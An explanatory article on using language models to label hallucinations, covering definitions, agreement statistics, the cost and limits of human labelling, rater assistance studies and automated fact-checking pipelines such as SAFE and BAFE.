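# Automated annotation of language model hallucinations as a substitute for human labelling

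## What a hallucination label is and how agreement is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluently even when what they write is wrong. They can attribute a real book to the wrong author or cite a court case that never took place. Researchers call such an error a hallucination, meaning a statement by a model that sounds plausible but is false, or that is not supported by the evidence it is checked against.

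An annotator is whoever goes through a language model's answer and marks its errors, and a label is the annotator's verdict on a piece of the answer. Annotators used to be people, but many are now other language models, often with web search. The case for using these models depends largely on how often their labels match a careful person's. Measuring this agreement takes care, partly because researchers have not always meant the same thing by "hallucination".

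### Support and truth

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who works on summarisation might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general question answering might not, because the reply is true.

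An annotator may have to judge either whether a given document supports a statement or whether the statement is true. The two answers can differ, since a summary can faithfully repeat a mistake in its source, and a true statement can lack support in the document. *ANAH* (Ji, Gu and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of labelled model answers, includes an example of a true but unsupported statement. The answer listed conditions that can cause hallucinations in people, and human annotators struck out the words "and migraines". Migraines can cause hallucinations, but the reference document, supplied in advance for checking the answer, mentioned epilepsy but not migraine.

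Liu and colleagues recount that "hallucination" first described machine translations unrelated to the source sentence, and then summaries containing material absent from the article. Summarisation researchers later distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which cannot be verified from the source but may well be true. The word was extended to plain falsehoods later, as models began answering questions without a source.

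Surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) now use "faithfulness" for support and "factuality" for truth, but usage still varies. In *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, human annotators label every answer for both. However, it defines faithfulness as following the user's prompt, so an answer based on a misreading of the question counts as unfaithful.

Liu and colleagues try to cover all of this with one definition. They break an answer *y* to an input *x* into claims, each a single checkable statement. The definition also requires a reference world, which might be a document, a database or the actual facts, and a policy for which source takes precedence when sources conflict. A truth function *T* then labels each claim true, false or unknown.

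*y* hallucinates if and only if *T*(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one claim *c* in *y*.

In the Holmes case, the reference world could be either the passage or the real world, and choosing one resolves the dispute. This is mostly bookkeeping, but many published hallucination rates could benefit from it.

### Four labels on one answer

The dataset from Ji and colleagues gives each sentence one of four labels: no hallucination, contradictory, unverifiable, or no fact. GPT-4 drafted the labels and people corrected them. In one example, a model answers a question about Omar Khayyam's contributions to mathematics in four sentences, and the annotator has a reference document about Khayyam.

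The text first describes Khayyam as a mathematician and poet, best known for algebra and geometry. The reference describes him as a polymath who contributed to mathematics, Persian poetry and other fields, and solved cubic equations geometrically. The label is "no hallucination."

The answer then credits Khayyam with a book called "Treatise on the Circumference of a Circle". In the reference's list of his surviving mathematical works, the one about circles is titled *On the division of a quadrant of a circle*. The claim is labelled "contradictory", and the correction replaces the title with the one in the reference. A *Treatise on the Circumference* does exist, but al-Kashi, another Persian mathematician, wrote it about three centuries after Khayyam died. A stricter annotator might have chosen "unverifiable", because the reference introduces the list with the word "include", so the list doesn't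 necessarily rule out another book.

The third sentence mentions Khayyam's work on the theory of numbers and his part in developing the decimal system. The reference supports the first claim with a passage on irrational numbers but contains nothing about decimals. The sentence is therefore labelled unverifiable, and the correction deletes the mention of the decimal system.

The answer ends, "I hope my reply is helpful." There is nothing here to check. Label: no fact.

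Ji and colleagues count both contradictory and unverifiable sentences as hallucinations, while the definition from Liu and colleagues excludes claims whose truth value is unknown. An early version of InternLM-7B, a small model from 2023, wrote some of the dataset's English answers without seeing the reference. Of its sentences, 24% were contradictory and 33% unverifiable, so its hallucination rate was 57% under the first definition and 24% under the second. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* makes the same distinction when the standard is the world at large, separating statements that contradict established knowledge from fabrications that nobody can check against any real-world evidence.

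### From whole answers to single tokens

The sentence about number theory and decimals was half right, which a single label for the whole sentence can't show. Annotators can also label units larger or smaller than a sentence.

The coarsest labels apply to a whole answer. They don't show where an error is, and they require a rule for how much error counts as hallucination. Under the *HalluScore* guidelines, a sound answer with some inaccurate information is still labelled "no hallucination", and the annotator records the inaccurate passage separately. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) counts a long answer as hallucinated when at least 10% of the names, dates and other entities checked in it lack support. The median answer in its data has 13 or 14 such entities, depending on the model that wrote it, so a typical answer can contain one invented name and not count as hallucinated.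 Many benchmarks label only whole answers. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) gives the example of HaluEval, a 2023 test set that covers several tasks.

Splitting the answer into claims allows the half-right sentence to get two labels, one for the claim about number theory and another for the claim about the decimal system. A model usually does the splitting. The claims are often reworded in the process, so a label on a claim may not correspond to particular words in the answer. Rewording can also change the meaning, and Liu and colleagues warn against turning "X is likely true" into "X is true".

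An entity span is the exact stretch of text that names a person, date, place, number or citation. It is easy to locate, and a web search can often show whether it is correct. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet picks out the entities in a long answer, searches the web for each, and labels it Supported, Not Supported or Insufficient Information. In the Khayyam answer, this method would probably catch the book title but might well miss the decimal system, which is neither a name nor a number. A false relation between two real people is also hard to label this way, because both names are correct.

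The smallest unit in common use is the token, the word or word fragment that a model generates at each step. A detector needs token-level labels to flag an error exactly where it occurs. Errors usually span several tokens, though. RAGTruth, a human-labelled dataset, contains 13,277 hallucinated stretches of text. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives their median length as five tokens, with only 10.5% one token long. Counting hallucinated tokens therefore weights errors by length, so a long fabrication counts for more than a wrong year that might do more harm.

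The boundaries of a hallucination are also partly a matter of convention. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* treats a word as hallucinated if more than half of its characters fall inside a marked stretch. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), human raters assisted by a model scored how accurately the marked tokens picked out real errors. Labels on maths and science answers scored 4.69 out of 5, and labels on computer code scored 4.40. The paper attributes the lower score to the difficulty of deciding where an error in code starts and stops.

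All this makes scores hard to compare across datasets. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, gives an example in which the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on the annotation.

### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight means supervising models when people cannot check all the output, or cannot check it well, without help. Both problems arise with hallucinations, because models write far more than anyone can read, and readers without specialist knowledge or a search engine miss many of the errors in what they do read. Oversight of hallucinations depends on labels. Developers count labels to measure how often a model hallucinates, and they use them to train detectors. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, for example, uses entity labels from Claude 4 Sonnet to train a smaller system to flag errors token by token. Developers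 can also train the model itself by rewarding answers that receive fewer hallucination labels. If the annotator repeatedly makes the same mistake, that mistake affects the measurement, the detector and the model.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest check on an annotator is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. One person independently labelled 50 of the entity spans in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* and matched the model's labels 84% of the time. With only 50 spans, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 92%. Percentage agreement also doesn't show whether the model more often labels correct spans as hallucinated or misses hallucinated ones.

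Fujikawa and Sato tested whether GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, could replace people in labelling short answers right or wrong. They used TruthfulQA, a 2022 set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, which already had human labels.

| | Human label: wrong | Human label: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini: incorrect | 869 | 83 | 952 |
| GPT-5 mini: correct | 4 | 897 | 901 |
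| Total | 873 | 980 | 1,853 |

Here the human labels are the standard, and a wrong answer counts as a hallucination. The 869 hallucinations that GPT-5 mini flagged are true positives (TP), and the 4 it missed are false negatives (FN). The 83 correct answers it flagged are false positives (FP), and the 897 it did not flag are true negatives (TN). Percentage agreement is (TP + TN) / N, where N is the number of items. This gives 1,766 / 1,853, or 95.3%. Three other ratios separate the kinds of error.

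- Recall, the share of real hallucinations that the annotator flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 869 / 873 = 99.5%.
- False positive rate, the share of correct items that it wrongly flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 83 / 980 = 8.5%.
- Precision, the share of flagged items that really are hallucinations: TP / (TP + FP) = 869 / 952 = 91.3%.

GPT-5 mini almost never labelled a wrong answer as correct. It labelled a fair number of correct answers as wrong, typically because they were hedged or incompletely phrased, according to Fujikawa and Sato. The estimated share of wrong answers is therefore 51.4% using its labels, compared with 47.1% using the human labels.

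The table probably overstates the model's performance a little. Fujikawa and Sato drew 2,000 answers, had GPT-5 mini re-check the ones it had marked incorrect, and dropped the 147 that it then labelled "factual". If people had labelled all 147 answers correct, the false positive rate on the first pass was 230 / 1,127, or about 20%. The actual first-pass rate is between 8.5% and about 20%.

Some agreement comes free. Two annotators who flag half of all items at random will agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts this:

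κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. GPT-5 mini marked 51.4% of the answers incorrect and people marked 47.1%. If their labels were independent, both would choose "incorrect" for 0.514 × 0.471 = 24.2% of answers and "correct" for 0.486 × 0.529 = 25.7%, so pₑ is about 0.499. Kappa is then (0.953 − 0.499) / (1 − 0.499), or about 0.91. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at the level expected by chance.

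This table has almost equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Datasets are often less balanced, and researchers disagree about how useful kappa is for those. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), on models that interpret satellite and aerial images, recommends kappa over plain accuracy for imbalanced data. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that kappa can fall towards zero when one class is rare, even for an annotator that does well on the rare class.

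A hypothetical example shows that both have a point. In a set of 10,000 items, 500 are hallucinations. An annotator that flags nothing agrees with the human labels 95% of the time, but its kappa is 0, which correctly reflects its inability to detect hallucinations. An annotator with the recall and false positive rate that GPT-5 mini had on TruthfulQA flags 498 of the 500 hallucinations and 805 of the 9,500 correct items. Its precision is 38%, and its agreement is 92%, lower than that of the annotator that flags nothing. Its kappa is 0.52, down from 0.91 on TruthfulQA, even though its recall and false positive rate are the same.

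A low kappa may reflect a poor annotator or a rare label, and you can't tell which from kappa alone. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models annotated the same outputs under identical prompts. On one category their percentage agreement was high but kappa was low, and the paper attributes the high percentage to heavily imbalanced labels. Kappa averaged 0.118 across all categories, whereas the minimum acceptable value is 0.60 by a common rule of thumb and 0.80 in some textbooks.

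*Balanced Accuracy* proposes averaging recall with the share of correct items that the annotator rightly passes. For GPT-5 mini that is (99.5% + 91.5%) / 2, or 95.5%, and it stays the same however rare hallucinations become. The paper adds that correcting for chance is unnecessary when the truth is known, but that condition is hard to meet for hallucinations. The human labels on TruthfulQA may be close enough to an answer key. One person's web searches on 50 entity spans are a weaker standard, and kappa, which assumes two fallible annotators, seems more appropriate there.

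## What human labelling costs and where it falls short

Kappa, recall and the other measures of agreement require human labels for comparison. For ANAH, the dataset with the Omar Khayyam example, Ji and colleagues describe the labelling process step by step and report the time and pay involved.

### Labelling ANAH

The task was about as easy as hallucination labelling gets, because every question came with an encyclopedia article that contained the full answer. Annotators did not have to search the web or decide which source to trust.

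For each sentence of an answer, software searched the article for the passage most likely to be relevant, using a keyword ranking combined with models that compare texts by meaning. It then extracted a window of about 400 tokens for English or 540 for Chinese. GPT-4 read the window and drafted an annotation, which consisted of the relevant fragment of the article, one of the four labels, and a correction if needed. When the search had missed the right passage and GPT-4 could not verify a sentence, it tried again with a window six times as long.

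Undergraduates then corrected the drafts. More experienced annotators reviewed the corrections and sent back comments, and this continued for several rounds until the work met the annotation platform's standards. Finally, specialists in language processing inspected the samples, passed 85% of them and returned the rest to be redone.

This process produced about 12,000 labelled sentences from about 4,400 answers. GPT-4's draft label matched the human label for 87% of sentences, though some of that agreement may come from people leaving drafts unchanged.

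Ji and colleagues report that an annotator typically needs 20 minutes per answer. They describe this as the burden that GPT-4's drafts were meant to reduce, so the work presumably went faster with a draft. Annotation takes this long even though the answers average fewer than three sentences, because the annotator has to find the right passage in a long article, choose a label and write a correction.

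The undergraduates earned 300 yuan a day, or roughly $42 at 2024 exchange rates. Each answer takes 20 minutes to label, so one person can label 24 in an eight-hour day, at 12.5 yuan per answer. One pass over the whole dataset would take about 1,470 hours and cost 55,000 yuan, which most research groups could afford.

### Scaling up

A successor to ANAH, which a model labelled, covers 196,930 answers. For people working at the same speed and pay, the sum is:

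- 196,930 answers × 20 minutes ≈ 65,600 hours
- 65,600 hours ÷ 8 ≈ 8,200 working days
- 8,200 days × 300 yuan ≈ 2.5 million yuan

The labelling would take one person about 33 years, for a single pass with no reviewer or second opinion. It would cost around $340,000, which is small next to the cost of training a large model. Time is the bigger obstacle, because even a hundred annotators would need about four months, and somebody would have to recruit, train and supervise them.

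*FActScore* (2023) splits a model-written biography into small claims, called "atomic facts", and counts how many of them Wikipedia supports. According to *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, the original human labels covered biographies of 183 subjects. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split the biographies into facts, and people corrected the facts and checked each one against Wikipedia. *FActScore* then used an automated annotator on 12 more models, and estimates that human evaluation could have cost $65,000, or about $5,400 per model. A developer using human labelling to compare successive versions of one model would face a similar cost for each version.

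For *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), which adapts the same method, three freelancers with fact-checking experience labelled 300 paragraphs containing 21 atomic facts on average. Each paragraph took 3 to 5 minutes to label, and the freelancers earned $2 for it. At that price, labelling 196,930 paragraphs would cost about $394,000. The total is close to the ANAH figure because the freelancers worked four to seven times as fast but earned far more per hour.

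The labelling also works out at 9 to 14 seconds per fact. For a tenth of the paragraphs, two people labelled the facts independently. They agreed on 74% of the facts from one model and 84% to 85% of those from the other two. Haste probably contributed to the disagreements.

Some evidence suggests that slower labelling is more accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had online workers judge whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The study scored their answers against the majority label of three people specially trained in fact-checking. In the first wave, workers without AI help rated about 25 sentences an hour and were right 75.1% of the time. In a later wave, after more practice, unaided workers were right 82.7% of the time, but the pace across all workers in that wave had fallen to 13 sentences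 an hour. The effects of practice and extra time are hard to separate, and the slower pace includes workers who had AI-generated material to read.

### What money does not buy

Undergraduates can check a sentence against an encyclopedia article, but checking most claims about surgery takes an expert. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) call expert labels expensive and time-consuming to produce in *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of model-written solutions in which experts marked the errors. Its datasets are small, which is consistent with that description. The part on US contract and evidence law has 40 solutions containing 522 sentences, and the part on surgery has 220 solutions containing about 2,400. Another part has 319 solutions to medical exam questions, but the experts verified only 222 as ready to use and based on unambiguous questions. A single expert's label may not settle a case,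 because clinicians often disagree.

Annotators also need expertise in the language they are labelling. *Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) built a dataset in English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish by having a model insert one error into each correct text. Annotators saw the original and altered versions side by side, which is far easier than finding an error in ordinary model output. The project still needed two trained native speakers for each language, and their agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.83 in English to 0.74 in Hindi. All four languages have tens of millions of speakers or more, and annotators for smaller languages would be harder to find.

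Labels also become less useful as models change. The ANAH answers came from GPT-3.5 and an early version of InternLM-7B, and the sentences in the DeepMind study date from late 2023 and early 2024. Most labels on those sentences are still correct because the relevant facts rarely change, but they describe the mistakes of old models. Measuring how often a new model hallucinates requires labelling its own answers. Old labels can still help to train an automated annotator. Ji and colleagues trained one on ANAH and checked it by hand on 100 sentence annotations for two models that had not contributed to the dataset. Its accuracy was similar, but both models were small and from 2023, so this is weak evidence that the labels would carry over to models several generations later.

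Finally, people are too slow to check answers as a model writes them. Even if an annotator needs only three minutes a paragraph, the user will usually have read the answer, and perhaps acted on it, before the annotator finishes. An organisation can hold back a legal brief until somebody has checked it, but it can't do that with an ordinary chatbot conversation.

### Confirmation bias

An annotator has to read a claim before checking it, and may then look for reasons to believe it. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already thinks. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied how it might affect people who oversee language models in *Confirmation Bias*.

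In one study, 106 freelancers in the UK each received 48 questions with two possible answers, covering contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an artificial language that very few people know. For each question, they gave the probability that each option was right, then gave a second estimate after seeing an answer from the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and a third after about 20 minutes of online research without AI help. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half of them also received research suggestions that GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer.

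GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants' final answers were correct 74% of the time without the suggestions and 73% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They spent roughly 1,700 hours on research in total, and on average they would have done at least as well by copying GPT-4's answer every time.

Doing research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. In their written explanations, they often treated finding nothing against the answer as a reason to believe it. One wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct.

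A small rise in confidence is reasonable when a source is usually right and a serious search turns up no contradiction. Participants' confidence also rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so their research was of some use. Because everyone saw GPT-4's answer, we can't tell from the experiment how the same people would have done if they had researched the question without it. The difficulty of the topics may explain as much of the result as bias does. Domain experts judged only 39% of the suggested lines of research for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

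A hallucination labeller without the relevant expertise can spend 20 minutes checking a false claim and become more confident that it is true. If the label records only the final verdict, people who use it later can't tell it from a correct one.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a model answered hard multiple-choice questions better than either people or the model alone. That result had encouraged hopes that people could supervise models more knowledgeable than themselves by questioning them. On factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one, and accuracy was highest when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. That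 strategy raises the score without anyone catching the model in an error. However, the pattern may also have arisen because people talked longer about harder questions.

### Rater assistance

An alternative to full automation is rater assistance, in which a person remains the judge and a model helps, for example by searching for evidence or pointing out possible flaws. The model does the slow work of looking things up, and the person might catch errors that the model misses. The danger is that the person defers to the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, warns that people who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always go along with it, which would leave little point in involving them.

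Sophie Bridgers, one of the lead researchers on the DeepMind study, described its aim in an earlier talk, *Scalable Oversight*. Ordinary annotators were worse at fact-checking than the assistant, and the assistant was worse than experts. The researchers hoped that annotators and the assistant together could match the experts.

Jain and colleagues trained the assistant, a version of the 2024 model Gemini 1.5 Pro, on fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the majority verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the majority as the assistant's confidence.

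On its own, the model was much more accurate than the online workers. But people did better on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower. The table compares accuracy on those sentences with accuracy on the full set. The human figures are for the majority vote of several people.

| Who decides | All 1,918 sentences | 280 low-confidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
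| People without help | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Model, with low-confidence sentences going to people without help | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| Model, with low-confidence sentences going to people shown its evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

The first gain comes from dividing the work between people and the model. People were 10.8 points better than the model on 15% of the sentences, so having them rate those sentences adds 1.6 points overall. When people rated every sentence, they did better with the model's help than without it, but still worse than the model alone.

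Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help on separate groups of workers, and only one significantly improved accuracy on the low-confidence sentences. It showed workers search results and selected quotations without the model's reasoning or verdict, and raised accuracy to 73.3%, from 67.3% for individuals without help. When the reasoning and verdict were added, workers were right 86% of the time when the model was right but did worse than unaided workers when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled. Presenting the model's case for both verdicts, as in a debate, didn't help either.

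Offering workers double their hourly pay for getting at least 80% of their ratings right did not make them more accurate overall, and they still tended to agree with the model when it was wrong.

The 91.3% figure probably overstates how much the assistance helped. Workers from earlier rounds could take part in the round that produced it, so some had already practised, and the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy. In the last wave, more practised workers with no assistance brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. Showing them the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Dividing the work was still more accurate than using the model alone in that wave, so that finding is more dependable than the benefit of assistance.

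*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an experiment that points to the same conclusion. In 2024, 1,501 members of the public judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, spending about 47 seconds on each. They could search the web and were shown GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as GPT-4o alone, which had no web access.

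The totals are similar, but the results differed widely depending on how confident GPT-4o was. When it was close to undecided, people were right 62% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. When it was confident, they would have done better to follow it, and the paper finds that they mostly went wrong by trusting their own research too much. In the other two studies, people trusted the model too much, but the conditions were different. Recchia and colleagues gave people a full answer on a subject they knew little about, and Jain and colleagues measured over-reliance for sentences where the model was unsure and often wrong. Here, GPT-4o supplied only a number, on topics that anyone could look up.

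The best policy in the experiment let GPT-4o decide the cases where it was confident and sent the rest to people. Showing those people GPT-4o's estimate made almost no difference.

In the August 2026 revision of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues calculate the effect of replacing GPT-4o with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, which is right on 86.4% of the statements by itself. The best policy would send 13.9% of the cases to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and people would add 0.4 percentage points to overall accuracy, down from 2.3. The calculation assumes that people respond to the new model's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's, and it concerns members of the public who spend less than a minute on each statement. Specialists with more time might improve accuracy more on the same cases, at a much higher price per label.

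## How an automated annotator checks an answer

An automated annotator for factual claims usually splits the answer into individual claims, looks for evidence on each one, and judges each claim against that evidence. An error in any of these steps may not be visible in the final label.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a model-written biography that can serve as an example. Its subject is Jonathan Haagensen, a Brazilian actor who grew up in the Vidigal favela of Rio de Janeiro and became known for playing Cabeleira in *City of God*, a 2002 film by Fernando Meirelles. The biography's last sentence says the film depicts the rise of organised crime in Rio's suburbs, was nominated for four Academy Awards and brought international attention to its cast.

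### Splitting the answer into claims

The splitting step takes in the whole answer and puts out a list of short statements. A model usually does this, with a few worked examples in its prompt. It might split the biography's last sentence like this:

- The film depicts the rise of organised crime in the suburbs of Rio de Janeiro.
- The film was nominated for four Academy Awards.
- The film brought international attention to its cast.

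None of these claims includes the film's title. A reader of the biography knows which film is meant from the previous sentence, but an annotator that checks claims one at a time doesn't have that sentence. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the same problem with the claim "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which is true of *The Devil's Advocate* but false of most other films. Nobody can check it without knowing which film it refers to. Some annotators therefore rewrite each claim so that it can be understood on its own, in this case by adding the film's title.

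*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the answer, and 13, or 3.2%, needed the surrounding text to make sense. Because the answers averaged 27 claims each, that 3.2% amounts to an average of nearly one claim per answer.

Splitting can also go too far or not far enough. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) warn in *ElementCheck* that a model may break a sentence into needlessly small pieces. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which a statement with several parts was left whole and the annotator accepted all of it on evidence for only part. The same could happen to "actor, model, and musician" in the Haagensen biography if a search finds only his films.

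*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that splitting helps only when each small claim comes with its own evidence and gets a reliable label. Otherwise, errors on the small claims distort the overall verdict. Reliability has to be high, because an annotator that labels 95% of claims correctly, with independent errors, gets all the claims in a 27-claim answer right only about a quarter of the time.

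Wang and colleagues' own method, ElementCheck, checks most sentences whole. A model lists the pairs of entities that a sentence links, such as a person and a film, and software joins the pairs into a graph. If the graph is connected and no two entities are more than three links apart, the annotator checks the full sentence at once. Otherwise it checks each pair separately, with the sentence as context. One refuted pair is enough to refute the sentence. Pairs that remain unclear are combined into a new claim with its context restored, and the annotator searches again. Of the sentences with connected graphs, 88.6% fall within the three-link limit. ElementCheck had the best average score of the methods Wang and colleagues compared, across five underlying models.

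### Evidence from a supplied document

When there is a reference document, it can simply be put in the annotator's prompt as evidence. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) used this method to label tokens in answers from three models that the human-labelled dataset RAGTruth doesn't cover. The answers were summaries of news articles, replies to questions based on supplied passages, and prose versions of restaurants' database records. The annotator, an open-weight model from 2024 called Qwen2.5-32B, received the source and the whole answer, and listed the stretches of the answer that the source contradicted or didn't support. Software then located each stretch in the answer and marked every token that overlapped it.

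Bar-Shalom and colleagues audited 90 of the answers, which contained 220 flagged stretches of text. The labels on summaries were good. In one case, a news article gave an airline ramp agent's shift hours, and the summary added that he was reportedly exhausted and that the airline was investigating. The annotator flagged both additions.

It did worse on the other two tasks, mainly by flagging text that the source supports. For example, because a record's address field was empty, it rejected the statement that a restaurant called Pizza Mizza is in Santa Barbara, even though the record's city field contained "Santa Barbara". The whole record was in the prompt, so it already had the evidence it needed. Clear cases where it failed to flag unsupported text were rare in the sample.

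Like the remark about migraines in ANAH, some of the flagged statements are true. An article about the blues guitarist B.B. King mentioned 30 Grammy nominations, and the summary called him a "15-time Grammy winner". The audit counts this as a contradiction that the annotator caught, but King did win 15 Grammys, which is consistent with 30 nominations. The statement is a hallucination by this dataset's rules because the article doesn't support it, but the article doesn't contradict it.

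### Evidence from web search

The Haagensen biography has no reference document. *FActScore*, the 2023 method that splits biographies into claims, would check it against a single Wikipedia page. This takes little work, but the page may lack facts that appear elsewhere. For example, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty mentioned the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, and Zhao and colleagues found him on the film's page but not on Flaherty's.

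SAFE, an annotator from 2024, searches Google instead. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, SAFE rewrites each claim to stand alone, drops claims that seem irrelevant to the question, and by default makes five searches for each remaining claim. From each search it reads only the top three snippets, the few lines of text that Google shows under a link.

Search snippets can mislead an automated annotator. When SAFE checked whether *City of God* had four Academy Award nominations, all five of its searches returned the same text from a page about the film's awards: "75 wins & 50 nominations. Academy Awards, USA." The 50 nominations are for awards of every kind, but the number appears right before the words "Academy Awards". SAFE concluded that the film had 50 Oscar nominations and rejected a true claim.

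Another claim was that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. His Wikipedia page describes his stage career over several paragraphs, but the snippets gave little more than his date of birth and some film titles. They also contained the notice "Missing: career plays", which Google adds when a page lacks some of the search terms. SAFE labelled the claim unsupported.

Zhao and colleagues built their own annotator, BAFE, to try Wikipedia first and Google second:

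1. GPT-3.5 splits the answer into claims.
2. A Llama model compares each claim with a retrieved Wikipedia page. If the page supports the claim, checking stops there.
3. GPT-4o mini rewrites each remaining claim to stand alone and writes one Google query. A model compares the claim with the titles and snippets of the top five results, after software has removed notices such as "Missing: career plays".
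4. A claim that neither source supports counts as an error.

For *City of God*, the single Google search returned a snippet from Wikipedia that gave the four nominations, and BAFE accepted the claim.

Zhao and colleagues compared the three methods on 786 claims from 18 biographies written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, all models from before 2025. Three university students with full internet access independently labelled every claim, and the majority label served as the standard.

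| Annotator | Evidence | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 69.97% | $0.021 | 0.67 minutes |
| SAFE | Five Google searches per claim | 84.48% | $0.493 | 28.70 minutes |
| BAFE | Wikipedia, then one Google search if needed | 89.31% | $0.067 | 7.17 minutes |

All three students gave the same label to 685 of the 786 claims. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.77. Here it measures only how consistent the human labels were. Some disagreements arose because the claims were ambiguous. For example, "City of Men is a TV series" is true of the series, but there is also a film of that name.

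BAFE matched the majority on 38 more claims than SAFE did. All the claims come from 18 answers about people, so the ranking might not hold for other subjects. The table also doesn't show how many false claims each method let through.

Zhao and colleagues attribute BAFE's lead to the fuller context on Wikipedia pages and to the noise that repeated searches add. Both explanations fit the two cases above. But BAFE also reads page titles, removes Google's notices and skips SAFE's relevance filter, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

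BAFE's design should reduce false alarms, because it flags a claim only if neither Wikipedia nor Google supports it. Suppose that Wikipedia fails to support 30% of true claims and that Google fails to support 20% of those. BAFE would then wrongly flag 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% of true claims. However, the second check also increases the share of false claims that BAFE accepts. If each check wrongly accepts 5% of the false claims it is given, BAFE accepts 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or almost 10%.

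Labelling the 196,930 answers by hand would cost around $340,000. At SAFE's price it would cost $97,000, and at BAFE's about $13,000. The last two figures are probably too high, because those answers are much shorter than the biographies. SAFE takes 29 minutes per answer, which is no faster than a person, but software can check many answers at once.

Much of SAFE's expense is avoidable. The biography contains several claims about *City of God*, and SAFE searches for each one without reusing earlier results. *EAVer* (2026) groups related claims and stores the evidence for reuse. It also searches only when the model isn't confident enough to judge a claim directly, which saves money but relies on the model being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong.

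An annotator can also read whole pages. Wang and colleagues test a version of ElementCheck that downloads the top five pages and picks out the most relevant passages. This should help with claims like the one about Gasalla, where the snippets were too short, but not when the page itself is out of date. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* found that the model sometimes accepted old or ambiguous web pages uncritically, a particular risk for claims about who holds an office or a record.

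### From evidence to verdict

In the last step, a model reads the claim and the evidence and chooses a label. ElementCheck's labels are "support", "refute" and "not enough information". For scoring, Wang and colleagues merge the last two into "not supported". BAFE has only two labels, so the claim that Haagensen grew up in Vidigal counts as an error if neither Wikipedia nor the Google results mention it.

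A failed search is stronger evidence against some claims than others. If an annotator searches for a court ruling by name and finds nothing, the ruling probably doesn't exist. But details of a minor actor's childhood may be true even if they don't appear in the top five results.

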